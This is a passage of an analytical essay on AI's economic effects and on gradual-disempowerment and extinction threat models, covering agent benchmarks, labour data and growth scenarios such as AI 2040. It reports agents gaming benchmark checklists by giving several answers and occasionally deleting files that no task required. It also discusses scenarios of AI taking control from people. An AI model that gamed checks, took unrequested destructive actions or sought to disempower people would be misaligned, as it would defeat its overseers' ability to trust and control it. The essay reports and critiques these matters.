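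If Davidson is right, the danger is that a few people end up ruling everyone else. That could be nearly as bad for most people, but it makes extinction harder to explain, because the rulers would want to stay alive.

### Is disempowerment an end state?

Critics often complain that gradual disempowerment is vaguer than sudden extinction, because both its steps and its ending are unclear, while "everyone dies" is a clear ending even if the steps are missing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about military AI, arguing that researchers still need a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment and that people may not notice the loss of control until they have given up their authority.

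Kulveit and colleagues suggest things to measure, such as the share of output that goes to AI, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. But they don't say what level of any of these would be dangerous. Outsiders can therefore observe movement along the chain without knowing how close the end state is.

Part of the confusion comes from using "disempowerment" for both a route and an end state. Gradual disempowerment is one route to permanent disempowerment, which a sudden takeover could also produce. As Sienicki and Sienicki use the latter term, people survive and may even prosper, so an account of it doesn't need to explain how anyone dies.

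This story does need to explain why nobody could reverse the loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that oppressive institutions in the past still depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Institutions that run on machines could fail people indefinitely without collapsing. This is a real mechanism, but nobody has seen it operate, and no measurement taken today can confirm that the loss would be permanent.

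### From lost influence to death

Kulveit and colleagues say disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or markets might stop producing what people need because people have so little to spend. Chin describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and people can't afford to survive.

Humans would not go extinct just because they couldn't pay for their own food. If feeding a person costs a dollar a day, feeding all 8.2 billion people costs about $3 trillion a year. That is less than 3% of world output today, and would be less than 0.3% if the economy grew tenfold. Food prices could rise a lot if machines competed for farmland, but a rich economy could still afford the food. The account has to explain why no government, charity or owner of machines would pay for it.

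Critch and Tsimerman's step from solar panels replacing farmland to people starving has a related gap. Losing farmland makes food scarcer and more expensive, which makes farming profitable again if hungry people have money. The step works only if they have already lost their incomes and nobody helps them. Even then, the hundreds of millions of people who grow much of their own food wouldn't starve for lack of a wage unless someone also took or polluted their land.

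Critch nevertheless considers this kind of ending likely. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gives a 50% chance, on top of other AI risks, that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050, and suggests pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as causes. He expects the process to begin with industries that can sustain an economy without people. Lifland says the AI in AI 2027 is waiting for the same thing. Outsiders could watch those industries develop, but the industries could also feed people, so their growth alone wouldn't show that extinction was coming.

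## From workplace adoption to economic transformation

Gradual disempowerment can begin only if companies hand much of their work to AI. The transformation that Altman and Amodei promise needs the same thing, and a capable model doesn't bring it about by itself. Several things have to happen first:

1. AI does a professional task well in a test.
2. It does the same task reliably at work.
3. Companies reorganise their work around it.
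4. Each worker produces more.
5. The effects spread across whole industries, changing prices, wages and the number of jobs.

Heaven's missing "Step 2" corresponds roughly to the middle three links. Researchers have measured the first link well but have much less evidence on the rest. Some of the best-known figures about jobs come from lists of tasks rather than observations of people at work.

### Tests on the work of bankers, consultants and lawyers

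Mercor, a company that sells expert-made training data to AI developers, built one of the more realistic tests, described in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Teams of professionals spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 projects, such as planning a wellness company's expansion abroad. The emails, spreadsheets and slide decks they produced came to about 166 files per project. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete only by navigating those files. Other experts tried a fifth of the tasks and took an average of 1.37 hours per task.

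An agent passes a task only if its answer meets every item on the task's checklist. The best of eight agents, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time on a single try. Every agent scored zero on at least 40% of its runs. The agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 completed 40% of the tasks at least once in eight tries, but no agent completed more than 13.4% of them in all eight tries.

Scores then rose quickly, partly because the checklists tested only whether the right answer was present. Agents could pass by giving several answers to a question with only one right answer. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning" and point out that a banker has to pick a number. Their September revision gives no credit for responses with several answers. They also cut the test to 240 tasks and made sure each had a single right answer an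 agent could find.

| Version | Best result on one try | Best result on every try |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, 480 tasks | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 13.4% on all eight tries (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| September 2026, 240 tasks | 68.6% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 56.3% on all four tries (GPT-6 Astra) |

Mercor's *APEX newsletter* has since reported a score of 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon on a revised set of tasks. The rise from 24% somewhat overstates the progress, because the revised tasks are clearer and because Mercor had published the original ones with their answers, which may have been in later models' training data. But agents have also improved on the original 480 tasks. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists top scores of about 68% in law, 67% in consulting and 56% in banking. Mercor's notes suggest that these scores include credit for partly finished work, in which case the comparable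 overall score in January was about 40%. The January results that Heaven drew on were out of date within months.

### From a test to dependable work

Whether an agent saves time at work depends on how often it succeeds and how long a person needs to check it. Suppose a task takes a person 80 minutes, about what Mercor's experts needed. Suppose also that the checker notices every failure and then does the task from scratch:

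Expected time = time to check + (1 − success rate) × 80 minutes

| Agent's success rate | With a 20-minute check | With a 40-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 24.0% | 81 minutes | 101 minutes |
| 68.6% | 45 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 82.4% | 34 minutes | 54 minutes |

In January the best agent would have saved no time. At 82.4%, the best agent saves more than half the time if checking is quick and about a third if checking is slow, and checking now takes longer than redoing the failures. The calculation leaves out errors that the checker misses, which may take far more than 80 minutes to fix. In 36 of Mercor's 30,720 runs, agents deleted files although no task required it. That is rare, but a company that ran agents thousands of times a day would see it every day.

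Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks reliability deserves its own measurements. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely hand over those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task, which makes it almost useless for unattended work. In a July talk, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, reported measurements of four things:

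- how consistent agents are;
- whether small changes in their surroundings throw them off;
- whether they can tell that they have failed;
- how much damage their failures do.

Over roughly two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Consistency appears to have improved since, based on Mercor's September figures, but even GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent agent, failed at least once in four tries on 44% of the tasks. Some failures occurred because agents didn't look for relevant information. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the project's emails and messages on only about 15% of its runs, although it was told they might contain useful information.

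### What estimates of exposure measure

Many predictions about jobs skip the second link, going straight from what AI can do to which workers it will affect. Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory tried to include that link in *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026). They started with a standard list of the tasks in each American occupation and earlier ratings of whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task. They then looked at which of those tasks people bring to Claude at work, and gave more weight to tasks Claude does by itself than to tasks where it assists.

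By the ratings, a language model could speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but people were using Claude for only about 33%. Programmers had the highest exposure of any occupation, at about 75%. Nearly a third of workers, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders, had no exposure.

The 94% was inferred from a task list, while the 33% was measured, but only for one company's product. Neither is a forecast of job losses. A task list breaks a job into separate tasks, so it can't show how much of a programmer's day is spent finding out what the customer wants, or who takes the blame when the program fails. Massenkoff and McCrory also checked employment directly and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs.

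### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, focuses on the steps between today's AI and economic transformation. They compare AI to electricity, which they also consider a "normal" technology, and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into four stages and argue that progress in one doesn't remove the limits on the next.

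| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | The difficulty of finding new approaches |
| Innovation, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | The gap between a capable model and a useful, reliable product |
| Adoption by people and companies | Individuals making simple apps | The time people need to learn and to change their habits |
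| Diffusion through society | Software tailored to each person | Changes to organisations, professional rules and laws |

Electricity shows why the last stage can take so long. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and every machine had to stand close to that shaft. Owners who only replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building around the flow of work. To do this, they had to design new factories and train workers. The big rise in American manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. The economic historian Paul David described this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

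Software development may be at the same stage as factories whose owners had just replaced the engine. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone understands well enough to take responsibility for. He estimates that writing code was about a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, making that third ten times faster would cut the total time by 30%, and making it instant would cut the total time by 33%. Even with instant coding, a team could produce at most 1.5 times as much unless it also changed how it decides what to build and how it delivers the product.

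This mechanism is plausible, but the thesis is hard to test as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor call the thesis "almost tautological" to people who share their assumptions, in a 2025 guide to the essay published in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They decline to say what 2035 or 2045 will look like, because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who expect superintelligence. However, they do predict that change will be slow, so large economic effects within a few years would be evidence against their view.

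### How far companies have got

Survey estimates of AI use range from 18% to 62%, mostly because the surveys cover different people and use different questions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* counts companies that use AI in at least one part of their business, based on a US Census Bureau survey. Nielsen's *AI Use in the Real World* summarises a survey of workers in the United States and Europe. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* includes people who use generative AI only at home.

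| American group | Date | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Companies, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers | early 2026 | 43% | Nielsen |
| Individuals, at work or at home | May 2026 | 62% | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |

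Large companies are well ahead in using AI. Among very large companies in information, finance and professional services, 50–60% use it. But 57% of the companies that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales. That looks more like adding a tool than rebuilding a company, though a survey that counts functions can't show how much a company has changed each one.

AI's effect on economic output depends more on how long people use it than on whether they have tried it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites an estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Even if AI doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would rise by at most 3.5%. The estimate is from 2024, and use has grown since, so the maximum is higher now. Nobody has an equally good estimate for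 the agents of late 2026, which can work for hours while the employee does something else.

### Output per worker

The best productivity studies follow people who do one kind of work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. The assistant suggested replies, and agents with access to it resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners improved by about 30%, while the most experienced agents hardly improved. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, finds that gains are similarly uneven across the research, with the same tool greatly increasing one worker's output and barely changing another's.

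Gains shrink when researchers look at whole jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, and the records showed no effect larger than 1% on earnings or hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could do much. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% said their companies used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

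Mercor's data help explain why the effect on a whole job is smaller. Mercor surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent only 47% of their time on the core work that its tasks imitate. The rest went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and wasted time. If an agent that succeeds 82.4% of the time, and whose work takes 20 minutes to check, cut the time spent on all core work by 57%, it would save 27% of the working week. Each person could then produce about 37% more, a large gain by historical standards. This estimate assumes that the tasks represent all of the core work, that meetings don't take up more time, and that there are enough customers for the extra output.

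National statistics are even harder to interpret. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes gains as measurable within narrow tasks and the evidence for whole economies as "early and mixed". The economist Alex Imas had agreed, but changed his mind in March. After a large upward revision to the American figures, he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that they were starting to show gains from AI. He may be right, but productivity also moves with the business cycle and other kinds of investment, and a national total can't separate these causes.

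### Missing white-collar jobs

If companies were replacing office workers with AI, the effect should appear in white-collar employment. In November 2026 Axios reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million shortfall came from companies not hiring workers rather than laying them off. The study names AI only as a possible cause.

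The fall in employment was measured, but the estimate of the missing 1.5 million also depends on how well the old trend describes a world without AI. The timing is hard to explain by AI alone. ChatGPT was five months old in April 2023, and almost three years later the best agent still failed three-quarters of Mercor's tasks. Interest rates had risen steeply in the meantime, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI could have reduced employment before it was good enough to do the work, if managers held back on hiring because they expected it to improve, but that would not be evidence that the second link holds.

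Data on young workers make a stronger case. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. They adjusted for problems that affect a whole company, such as falling sales, so those can't easily explain the gap. Although the employment figures are measured, the ranking of occupations relies on estimates of exposure.

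Layoffs are less informative. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Narayanan adds that in every case he and his colleagues examined, the company was under financial pressure and found AI a convenient explanation. But layoff counts also leave out companies that use AI to avoid replacing people who leave.

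Making workers more productive doesn't always reduce their number, because lower costs can increase demand. Narayanan points to radiologists, whose numbers have grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that AI would soon replace them, and to translators, whose numbers have been roughly stable even though AI has been nearly as good as them for years. Employment depends on how much more people buy as the price falls. If AI halves the labour each translation needs, translators keep their jobs only if customers order twice as many. Demand may keep up for a while and then stop growing, so employment that is stable today could still fall once AI does nearly all of the work.

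### User growth, revenue and automated research

Narayanan and Kapoor say that "deployment is not diffusion" in reply to their critics, who often point out how fast people took up ChatGPT. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still have to find a use for it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply once the curious had signed up, since it took another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users.

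That slowdown didn't last. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, so the growth no longer looks like a brief burst of curiosity. The distinction still holds, though, because a billion people asking only for recipes wouldn't transform an economy.

Revenue is a better objection, because customers who keep paying presumably get something for their money. OpenAI's $50 billion a year is less than 0.05% of world output, so even if customers gained ten times what they paid, the effect on the economy would be hard to see. The growth rate is a stronger challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will take decades to diffuse. OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled in the past year, and three more years at that pace would take it above $1.3 trillion a year, or more than 1% of world output. Their timeline would then look too slow.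 If growth stays as flat as it was in October and November, they will look right.

Scott Alexander and others object that AI which improves itself could overwhelm all these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of the limits lie outside the AI. Clinical trials, legal reforms and companies that change slowly would still delay the effects of a better model. In his July talk, Narayanan accepted that AI might soon build its own successor, but denied that superintelligence or a transformed economy would automatically follow. He also doubted that AI was close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, apart from a few exceptions in narrow fields, such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. His doubt now looks too pessimistic for mathematics, though that is a field where computers can check proofs. Live Science reported in September that OpenAI's agents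 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow.

Results on research questions without checkable answers give him more support. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote on open-ended research questions. They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and those without. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a related assumption, that developers can't build much more capable AI without first learning from its use in the real world. If they can, capability may far outpace adoption.

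Companies that are slow to reorganise delay the economic growth in the transformation story. But in the extinction story in AI 2027, Agent-4 becomes dangerous inside the company that built it, before most other companies have reorganised.

Old companies may also not need to change if new ones replace them. The title of Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new firms with better methods drive out established ones. A start-up can design its work around AI from the start, as a new factory could be designed around electric motors. This could speed up the third link a lot in software, where a small team can reach customers everywhere. It would help less in medicine or law, where a new firm needs the same licences and faces the same courts as an old one.

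### The Citrini scenario

The transformation story usually treats each of these links as good news for the economy. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah imagined the opposite, a crash that happens because AI works. In their preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises the chain:

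1. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers.
2. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs.
3. People who have lost well-paid jobs cut their spending.
4. Some of them default on their mortgages. Software companies default too, because their customers use AI to write their own programs.
5. By June 2028 American unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38%.

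Share prices fell the day after the essay spread. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion.

Economists disputed two parts of the chain. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that the first two steps would happen more slowly. Companies wouldn't necessarily adopt AI at an accelerating rate even if AI helped to improve itself. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. Replacing office workers on this scale would also require far more computing power, and the price of that power would rise until people were cheaper for some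 tasks. Flight noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year.

The other dispute is about the third step, from layoffs to falling demand. Cingari (2026), in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, reports the general view that productivity booms have fuelled growth. Lower costs lead to lower prices or higher profits, and consumers or owners spend the gains. Flight argued that the scenario could happen only if income from labour collapses and the owners of capital spend nothing.

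This standard is too strict. Suppose companies cut wages by $100 billion, workers would have spent $90 billion of that, and the owners spend or invest $60 billion of the extra profit. Demand then falls by $30 billion even though the owners are spending heavily. Lower prices, interest-rate cuts or government payments could make up the shortfall, and companies' spending on AI in the second step also adds demand for buildings and chips. Much of that equipment comes from abroad, as Furman noted, so it supports fewer American jobs. Citrini has to explain why all of this would not be enough to make up the shortfall, and Flight has to explain why it would.

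Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, pointed to a milder historical case, the "Engels' pause" in Britain during the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew but wages stagnated. It supports the idea that owners can take most of the gains from a new technology for decades, but not the idea that demand would suddenly collapse, since the British economy kept growing throughout.

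In November 2026 American unemployment was 4.0%. To match the scenario, it would have to rise by 6.2 percentage points in 19 months, faster than in the financial crisis, when it took 22 months to rise by five points. Hiring had stalled, which fits the first step but also the other explanations for the missing white-collar jobs. The fourth step is easier to tell apart from an ordinary slowdown, because Citrini expects defaults among borrowers with good credit and previously secure, well-paid jobs. Lenders would see those defaults in their monthly figures well before 2028.

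## Growth models and the AI 2040 scenario

Workplace studies measure one task or job at a time. To forecast AI's effect on a whole economy, economists have to combine such measurements in a model, and their models give very different results. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. The lowest figure would leave the economy about 1% larger after ten years than it would have been without AI, and the highest would make it about 13 times as large. Much of the disagreement is about the work AI can't do and how much that work limits growth in the rest of the economy.

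### Adding up the cost savings

Daron Acemoglu made the best-known cautious estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a simple rule:

Productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy. He assumed that within ten years companies would find it worth using AI for a little under a quarter of that, or 4.6% of all work. He estimated that AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by about 27%, the average from two experiments, including Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer-support agents. Labour makes up only about half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%.

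4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

That gain is for the whole decade, so it amounts to less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year estimate to 0.53%, because the experiments used tasks that are fairly easy to learn and check, and AI would probably save less on harder ones.

The rule works well for small changes. If companies save a seventh of the cost of a twentieth of their work, they can't save much overall. The inputs are easier to dispute, because the experiments predate today's agents and the figure of just under a quarter comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics expects generative AI to make the American economy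 about 3.5% more productive over a decade, which is between those two estimates.

Even generous inputs to the rule don't produce explosive growth. If companies used AI for the whole 20% and saved twice as much on each task, the rule would give 5.8% over ten years. The rule counts each saving once and leaves out new products, new science and extra machines that companies buy with the money they save. Some forecasts from 2023 were already higher. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of 1.5 extra percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek.

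Many economists expect only moderate growth even if AI improves very fast. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) summarises a survey that asked economists and AI experts to imagine extremely rapid AI progress by 2030. They predicted that the American economy would be growing 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, and that 55% of adults would be working or looking for work, which would mean about 10 million fewer jobs.

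### How growth could feed on itself

If a factory has ten workers and ten machines, an eleventh machine adds little because nobody is free to run it. Economies have the same problem, since they can build machines much faster than they can raise and train people. This helps explain why output per person in the richest countries has grown by only about 2% a year since 1900, the figure given in Tom Davidson's 2021 Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

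If machines could do everything the workers do, the factory could use its profits to buy more machines and more machine workers together. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of this research, say this lets capital "self-replicate". Machine workers could also do research that improves each new generation of machines, which lets capital "self-improve".

Whether growth accelerates depends on how strong the two effects are together. Let a measure how much output rises when the economy doubles everything it can manufacture, so that output grows by a factor of 2^a. Let r measure how much productivity rises when the total amount of research doubles, by a factor of 2^r. If machines and research both grow in line with output, there are three possibilities:

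- a + r > 1: growth accelerates;
- a + r = 1: growth continues at a steady rate;
- a + r < 1: growth slows, unless something else, such as the population, grows too.

Today a is about 0.4, because people do most of the work and can't be manufactured. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) implies that r is about a third. The sum is roughly 0.73, too low for an explosion. If machines replaced all human labour and nothing else were scarce, a would rise to 1 and the sum to about 1.3. Each doubling of the economy would then take 81% as long as the one before. If the first took ten years, the infinitely many later doublings would together take only about 43 more. No real economy can double infinitely many times, so the formula can show that growth would accelerate but not where it would stop.

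Davidson relied on this kind of reasoning, and so did Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). All three considered explosive growth this century plausible but not certain. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns the argument into a simulation in which investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Under its default settings, 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, immediately goes into developing AI. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls this result unrealistic. That amount is about 17 times the yearly average in S&P's projection for six of the biggest spenders. Epoch AI attributes such results to assumptions such as AI being able to replace people at every task without robots or other equipment, and advises against reading the model's results as precise predictions.

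Robots and power stations take time to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-part analysis from 2026, estimates how fast the economy could grow if free robots and AI replaced every worker and production methods otherwise stayed the same. Factories that make machines are only a small part of the American economy, so the country would first have to build many more of them. Energy production could double in about four years, and the next doubling would take about half as long.

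The loop also requires people to reinvest the income from the machines. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde modelled automation and got annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore differ by a factor of five on growth if they make different assumptions about saving.

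### Weak links

The formula with a and r assumes that an economy can make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, thinks it often can't. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, even though most of its other parts worked. Jones also points out that an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive.

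This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. If a share s of the work stays as slow as before and the rest becomes k times faster:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If 90% of the work becomes 100 times faster and the other 10% stays at the same speed, the whole becomes about 9 times faster (1 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 9.2).

| Share of work that becomes 100 times faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
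| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the first 90% of the work multiplies speed by about 9, and automating the last 10% multiplies it by another 11. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, therefore expects the large gains to come late, after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti build this into a growth model with a number, σ, for how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. For an economy with two tasks and a σ of 0.5:

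Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

If the economy produces 2 units of each task, output is 1. An infinite amount of the first task would raise output only to 2. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so Jones estimates that even infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between then and 2023. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people have, so the economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines, but it gains slowly while people still do some essential tasks.

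Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but incomes don't become infinite until around 2060. Jones and Tonetti call these results preliminary. They relied partly on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks companies had automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement".

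The usual reply is that AI may automate the slow part too. Companies would have a strong incentive to try, because once 90% of the work is 100 times faster, the remaining 10% takes up 92% of the total time, and anyone who can speed it up stands to make a fortune. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that physical work will soon be automated too, because an AI that can do every remote job already has the skills to operate a robot. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest case.

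*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to these bottlenecks. Both sides can use the same formula and still disagree, because they put in different values for s. The optimists' case requires s to fall almost to zero soon. Simulations by RAND suggest how much growth depends on taking people out of the process. Between 2025 and 2045, fully autonomous AI agents added an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth compared with AI that remained a tool, which would make the economy about twice as large by 2045 as it would be with AI tools alone.

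Weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up the harm, because AI has to improve nearly every link to make the economy much more productive, while an attacker has to break only one. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system, which could do great damage long before AI had made everyone rich.

### The economy in AI 2040

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which s does fall almost to zero. It describes a policy, Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. The scenario is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", and the group gives something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening. But the group presents most of what follows the agreement as a prediction of the plan's results, so readers can judge the economics as a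 conditional forecast.

Kokotajlo explained the economics in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded that month. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, fills in some of the figures. The main steps are:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop AI from rapidly improving itself and to make AI research public.
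2. AI improves more slowly and matches the best human experts in nearly every profession by the mid-2030s. Governments then hold it at that level.
3. Companies build more chips and run more copies of the AI, which takes over desk jobs. Robots later do the same for physical jobs.
4. Output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments fear that even faster growth would be destabilising, so they limit it to about one doubling a year with tradable permits for computing power and robots.
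5. Revenue from the permits pays for a citizens' dividend, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.
6. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work.

The third step drives the growth. Kokotajlo compares the AI systems to a population that grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, doubling once or twice a year. At first, this population is too small to matter. If AI initially does as much work as 1% of the human workforce and doubles every year, the combined workforce grows by 1% in the first year, 14% in the fifth and 56% in the eighth. If output grows in proportion, economic growth looks almost normal for several years before it rises sharply.

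Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes a passage from the scenario in which, by 2033, companies run 60 million AI agents continuously at 20 times human speed. Those agents would match the working hours of about 5 billion people working 40 hours a week, more than the world employs today.

Alexander gives an example of why countries might accept a limit on growth. If the American and Chinese economies started out the same size, and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. China would have good reason to fear that. That fear makes the fourth step easier to believe, but the same difference in growth also gives each country a reason to cheat.

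According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a footnote puts the growth of world output during the 2030s at about 200-fold, which averages 70% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend thinking about how rich such rates would make people. Over 15 years, growth of 4.7% a year doubles output, growth of 16.6% a year multiplies it by ten, and one doubling a year multiplies it by almost 33,000.

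The dividend of $1.6 million for each of about 340 million Americans would cost $540 trillion a year, roughly 17 times everything the country produces now. Alexander says the dollar amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation, so they are hard to compare with today's incomes. But taken at face value, they require American output to double more than four times by 2035, even if the government paid out all of it.

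### What the scenario assumes

Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows such an explosion, but they argue that it would require five conditions that probably won't all hold in the next 10 to 15 years. Applied to AI 2040, their list separates the steps the scenario explains from those it largely assumes.

| Condition | How AI 2040 meets it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy | Expert-level AI does desk jobs, then robots do physical ones | Factories can double the number of chips and robots every year |
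| People keep spending heavily on what machines make | Machines can do nearly every job, so few human bottlenecks remain | People don't insist on human carers or teachers, and land and minerals don't run short |
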